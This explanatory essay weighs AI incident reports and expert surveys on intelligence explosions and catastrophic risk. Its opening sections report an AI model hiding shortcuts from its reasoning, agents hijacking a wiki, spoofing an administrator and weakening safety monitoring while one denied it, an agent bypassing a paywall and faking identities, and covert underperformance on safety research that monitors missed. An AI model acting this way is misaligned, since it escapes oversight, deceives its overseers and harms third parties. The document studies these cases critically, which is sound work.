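Faster research doesn't show what the resulting systems make more likely when people use them. One informative case is a training mistake that Google described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the reasoning that the model wrote before answering. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, while the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

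Someone who monitored only the written reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. The model's written reasoning was a useful proxy for its behavior until training put pressure on that reasoning. Google cites the episode to illustrate why it doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning. The case is good evidence about optimization pressure but little evidence about capability, since it didn't include a comparison between a weaker model and a stronger one.

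By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to a count by *Fortune*. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. They also made an account whose name looked identical to an administrator's by replacing a Latin letter with a Cyrillic one. In two cases that OpenAI reported on October 20, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them falsely denied it. According to ABC News, OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

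Bot Mutiny reports that Claude got around a paywall to collect vote counts in Georgia for an internal statistics project, though nobody had asked it to. In a British government security test, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code.

In several of these cases, the agent was working on an assigned task and used means that nobody had authorized, such as someone else's website or a false identity. The instrumental convergence thesis predicts this behavior, but so does the simpler explanation that training rewards agents for finishing tasks and seldom penalizes them for how they do it. Either way, the cases are a reason to be less reassured when a chatbot rejects a harmful plan that someone describes to it, as GPT-4o did in Thorstad's test. They are far from enough to support the much stronger claim that the argument for catastrophe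 needs. Moody objects even to calling the agents "rogue", because the word likens them to people and obscures other important issues.

*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) compares models on matched coding tasks, framed either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items under the first framing and about 16 percent under the second, without saying that it was doing worse work. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause, and its monitors mostly missed the underperformance. Two models can't establish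 a trend, but if AI systems do much of a company's research, a gap like this would slow its safety work relative to the rest.

### Nineteen cases out of how many?

A list of incidents includes only those that someone noticed and chose to publish. METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found vulnerabilities, which makes it more likely that some misbehavior went unseen. OpenAI also seems to have known about the wiki incident for months before it became public. Such a list can also make misbehavior look more common than it is, because strange and alarming cases attract more attention than the millions of uneventful tasks.

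People also use models more as they become more capable. Suppose agents misbehave 10 times in a million tasks. If a better model halves that rate but people give it ten times as many tasks, the number of incidents rises from 10 to 50. Someone who saw only the incident count would conclude that the agents had become less safe, even though each task had become safer. Total harm might still have grown, and the public may care more about that than about the rate.

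These records also lack a default distribution. An agent that breaks into a system without authorization once in 10,000 jobs would be alarming if human contractors with the same access did so once in 10 million jobs, but not if they did so once in 5,000. Without such a comparison, an incident can show that an agent can do something, but not how much more likely the agent made that outcome. The controlled tests of reward hacking described earlier include comparisons, but they use smaller and safer tasks.

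The companies hold the most useful data, including the number of tasks, the agents' access and older models' results on the same work. Outside evaluators see what the companies agree to show them. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities midway through METR's assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion. That division is one of the few figures that would show whether safety work is getting a growing share of a faster research process.

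## What expert surveys and forecasts say

Nobody has yet observed an intelligence explosion, so several groups have asked informed people how likely one is and, separately, how good or bad they expect AI's effects to be.

### The 2023 survey on explosive progress

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey with questions on both. In October 2023, the researchers wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, offering $50 to take part. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15 percent) responded. Most questions went to a random subset, and about 300 people answered each question about an intelligence explosion.

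In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), one group of respondents judged the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Of this group, 29 percent thought the argument was probably correct, 24 percent gave it about even odds, and 47 percent thought it was probably wrong. Someone can agree that the feedback could cause this acceleration without expecting it to, so these percentages are not quite estimates of how likely the acceleration is.

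Two other groups assumed that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave these median probabilities for what would follow:

| Event | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Technological progress speeds up dramatically, for example tenfold | 20% | 80% |
| Machines become vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 60% |

The answers had hardly changed since 2016. The typical respondent thus expected a dramatic speed-up eventually, but probably not a sudden one. A single jump to a faster pace would also fit the question's description, so we can't tell from the answers how many respondents expected a self-sustaining acceleration.

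### Weight at both ends

Nearly all respondents also divided 100 percent among five possible long-run effects of such machines on humanity:

| Effect | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (such as rapid growth in human flourishing) | 10% | 23% |
| Good overall | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| Bad overall | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad (such as human extinction) | 5% | 9% |

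Many of the researchers were unsure which extreme to expect. Grace and colleagues found that 64 percent of respondents gave some probability to both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome. Of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48 percent still gave at least 5 percent to an extremely bad outcome, and 59 percent of those who leaned the other way gave at least 5 percent to an extremely good one. The mean probabilities, 23 percent for an extremely good outcome and 9 percent for an extremely bad one, would be the same if each respondent had been certain of a single outcome and those shares had chosen the extremes, but then the median for each extreme would be zero.

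That is much weaker than Dichotomy, the claim that almost nothing lies between the extremes. A respondent who put 1 percent on each extreme and 98 percent on the middle would count among the 64 percent. On average, respondents put 32 percent on the two extremes together, so at most 36 percent of them can have put 90 percent or more there. Reaching that limit would require everyone else to put almost nothing there.

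But the survey results can't refute the philosophical version, because "rapid growth in human flourishing" requires far less than a future close to the best possible.

Respondents to the 2023 survey gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Although they expected this sooner, the mean probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 percent.

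### Panels from 2025 and 2026

Grace's team ran the survey again in 2024, but the results were not yet out when AI Impacts published its *FAQ* on the method in October 2025. The newer panels below used different questions, so their results can't be added to the table above.

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot with eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on other questions. Participants estimated the chance that, before 2029, AI would progress as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 percent among experts and 8 percent among superforecasters. When they assumed that AI had outdone human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians were 20.5 and 18 percent, which removed most of the disagreement between the groups.

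The two groups remained far apart on the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling within a year, the experts' median was above 18 percent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. The gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Superforecasters cited physical and technical barriers and the likelihood of human intervention. The exact figures mean little with so few participants, but it is informative that people who nearly agreed about faster research still disagreed about its effects on the world.

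Interviews explain such disagreements better than surveys do. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly dismissed the idea of recursive self-improvement. Researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles, such as telling a groundbreaking idea from a mediocre one. Company researchers said that academics had not seen the pace of progress from the inside. Skeptics answered that companies dependent on investors have reason to exaggerate.

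The Forecasting Research Institute also regularly surveys a larger panel. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from April and May 2026, experts gave a 35 percent chance that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as electricity, 24 percent that it would matter as much as agriculture, and 11 percent that it would matter as much as the rise of humans. Those who had answered the same question nine months earlier now expected a somewhat larger impact. The scale measures only the size of the impact, so a golden age and a catastrophe could get the same score.

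A later round, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The experts' median forecasts were:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
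|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The next round covered benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes forecasts of a ten-year rise in life expectancy and over a million fewer deaths from disease if progress is rapid. Together, the two rounds are the best survey evidence that people expect more capable AI to make both very good and very bad outcomes more likely. But the median expert gave a 90 percent chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe throughout the century in the rapid scenario. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of capability, since a world with rapid progress might differ in other ways, such as weaker regulation.

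Sandle's November 2026 article, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 35 percent of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Concern has probably grown, but the two surveys' questions and samples differ too much to tell by how much.

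### Forecasts and warnings from late 2026

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) is the most detailed public warning. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They define an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of AI progress into months or less, but don't estimate how likely one is.

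Chan and colleagues' argument depends on whether extra research effort outpaces the growing difficulty of finding ideas. It does if *r*, the measure they use, is above 1, and estimates from three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range once AI did all the research, and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. They call the evidence preliminary and mixed, and say that productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the level needed.

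They expect an explosion to bring forward both medical cures and extreme risks, but say harm could come first. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI better than any human expert. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. His 20 percent forecast is bolder than that of the experts in METR's pilot, who gave the same probability to only a tripling of the pace of progress and allowed over a year more for it to happen.

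In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Until recently, he thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his forecast. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel are far more cautious, even though their definition of artificial general intelligence covers only non-physical work. They gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that it exists. If that happens, their median date for it is 2050.

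Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that in September he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026) reports that by November he was warning of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He argues that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. The Goodhart experiments support that part of his argument, but the step from gaming a grader to taking over needs further premises about what such models would do with more power.

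### How wording changes the answer

"High risk" could mean 10 percent to one listener and 60 percent to another. Asking for numbers removes that ambiguity but introduces other problems. Grace and colleagues asked one group for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5 percent. They asked a second group for the probability that human inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and the median was 10 percent. Inability to control AI is only one way that AI could cause that outcome, so the second event can't be more probable than the first.

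The mean answer to the broader question was 16 percent, but in the five-part question respondents gave all "extremely bad" outcomes an average of only 9 percent. Perhaps they gave extinction a lower probability because they had to divide the total among five outcomes. Wording affects dates even more. Respondents gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at all *tasks* by 2047, but at all *occupations* only by 2116.

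The most extreme case comes from a separate study by Karger and colleagues. College graduates' estimates of extinction risk from AI fell almost a millionfold when the researchers first showed them examples of very unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and asked for odds in the form "1 in X". Katja Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that a researcher who believed in a one-in-a-million risk would enter 0 or 1 percent, not 5. This is a fair defense of the median, but it doesn't show that 5 percent is more accurate than the much lower estimates.

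### Who answers, and what they share

A 15 percent response rate leaves a lot of room for bias. Among respondents, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. Depending on what nonrespondents believe, the share among all invited researchers could be anywhere from 6 to 91 percent. Grace's indirect evidence makes the ends of that range implausible. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it, and respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same 5 percent median for extinction or disempowerment as the whole group.

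It is less clear whether thinking more about AI makes people more worried. Grace and colleagues report that 71 percent of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10 percent chance. Elsewhere they report a median of 5 percent for the same group, so at least one figure must be wrong.

Smaller panels are even more selective. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited, and found many of them through papers on self-improvement or through other participants. Epoch AI studied a group of people who had volunteered to forecast AI progress in 2025. Three-quarters of them gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10 percent chance, about twice the share in Grace and colleagues' survey.

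Adding more experts doesn't remove errors they share. Suppose each expert's estimate is off by 10 points because of an assumption everyone makes, and typically by another 20 points for reasons particular to that expert. Averaging 100 experts' estimates cuts the individual error to about 2 points, and averaging 10,000 cuts it to 0.2, but the shared 10 points remain. Tom Davidson, who helped build one of the growth models described earlier, co-wrote the September statement, so it isn't independent confirmation of those models, and its 22 names don't represent 22 separate estimates.

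### Forecasts that have come due

No one has a track record of forecasting intelligence explosions, but some shorter-term AI forecasts can be checked. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. In 2023, respondents to a survey by Grace and colleagues thought it would take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026.

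Not all forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress. Epoch AI found that the median forecast of its worried volunteers was mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research. This is a reason to take their views on the speed of progress seriously, but a much weaker reason to trust their views on extinction, because predicting benchmark scores doesn't test whether someone understands how a more capable system would use its power or how governments would respond.

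Grace gives two reasons to collect such guesses anyway. People used to claim that nobody who worked in AI worried about extinction, and the surveys disproved that. Governments also have to decide whether to speed up or restrain AI, and any decision relies on somebody's guess about the consequences. Making that guess explicit at least lets others question the assumptions behind it.
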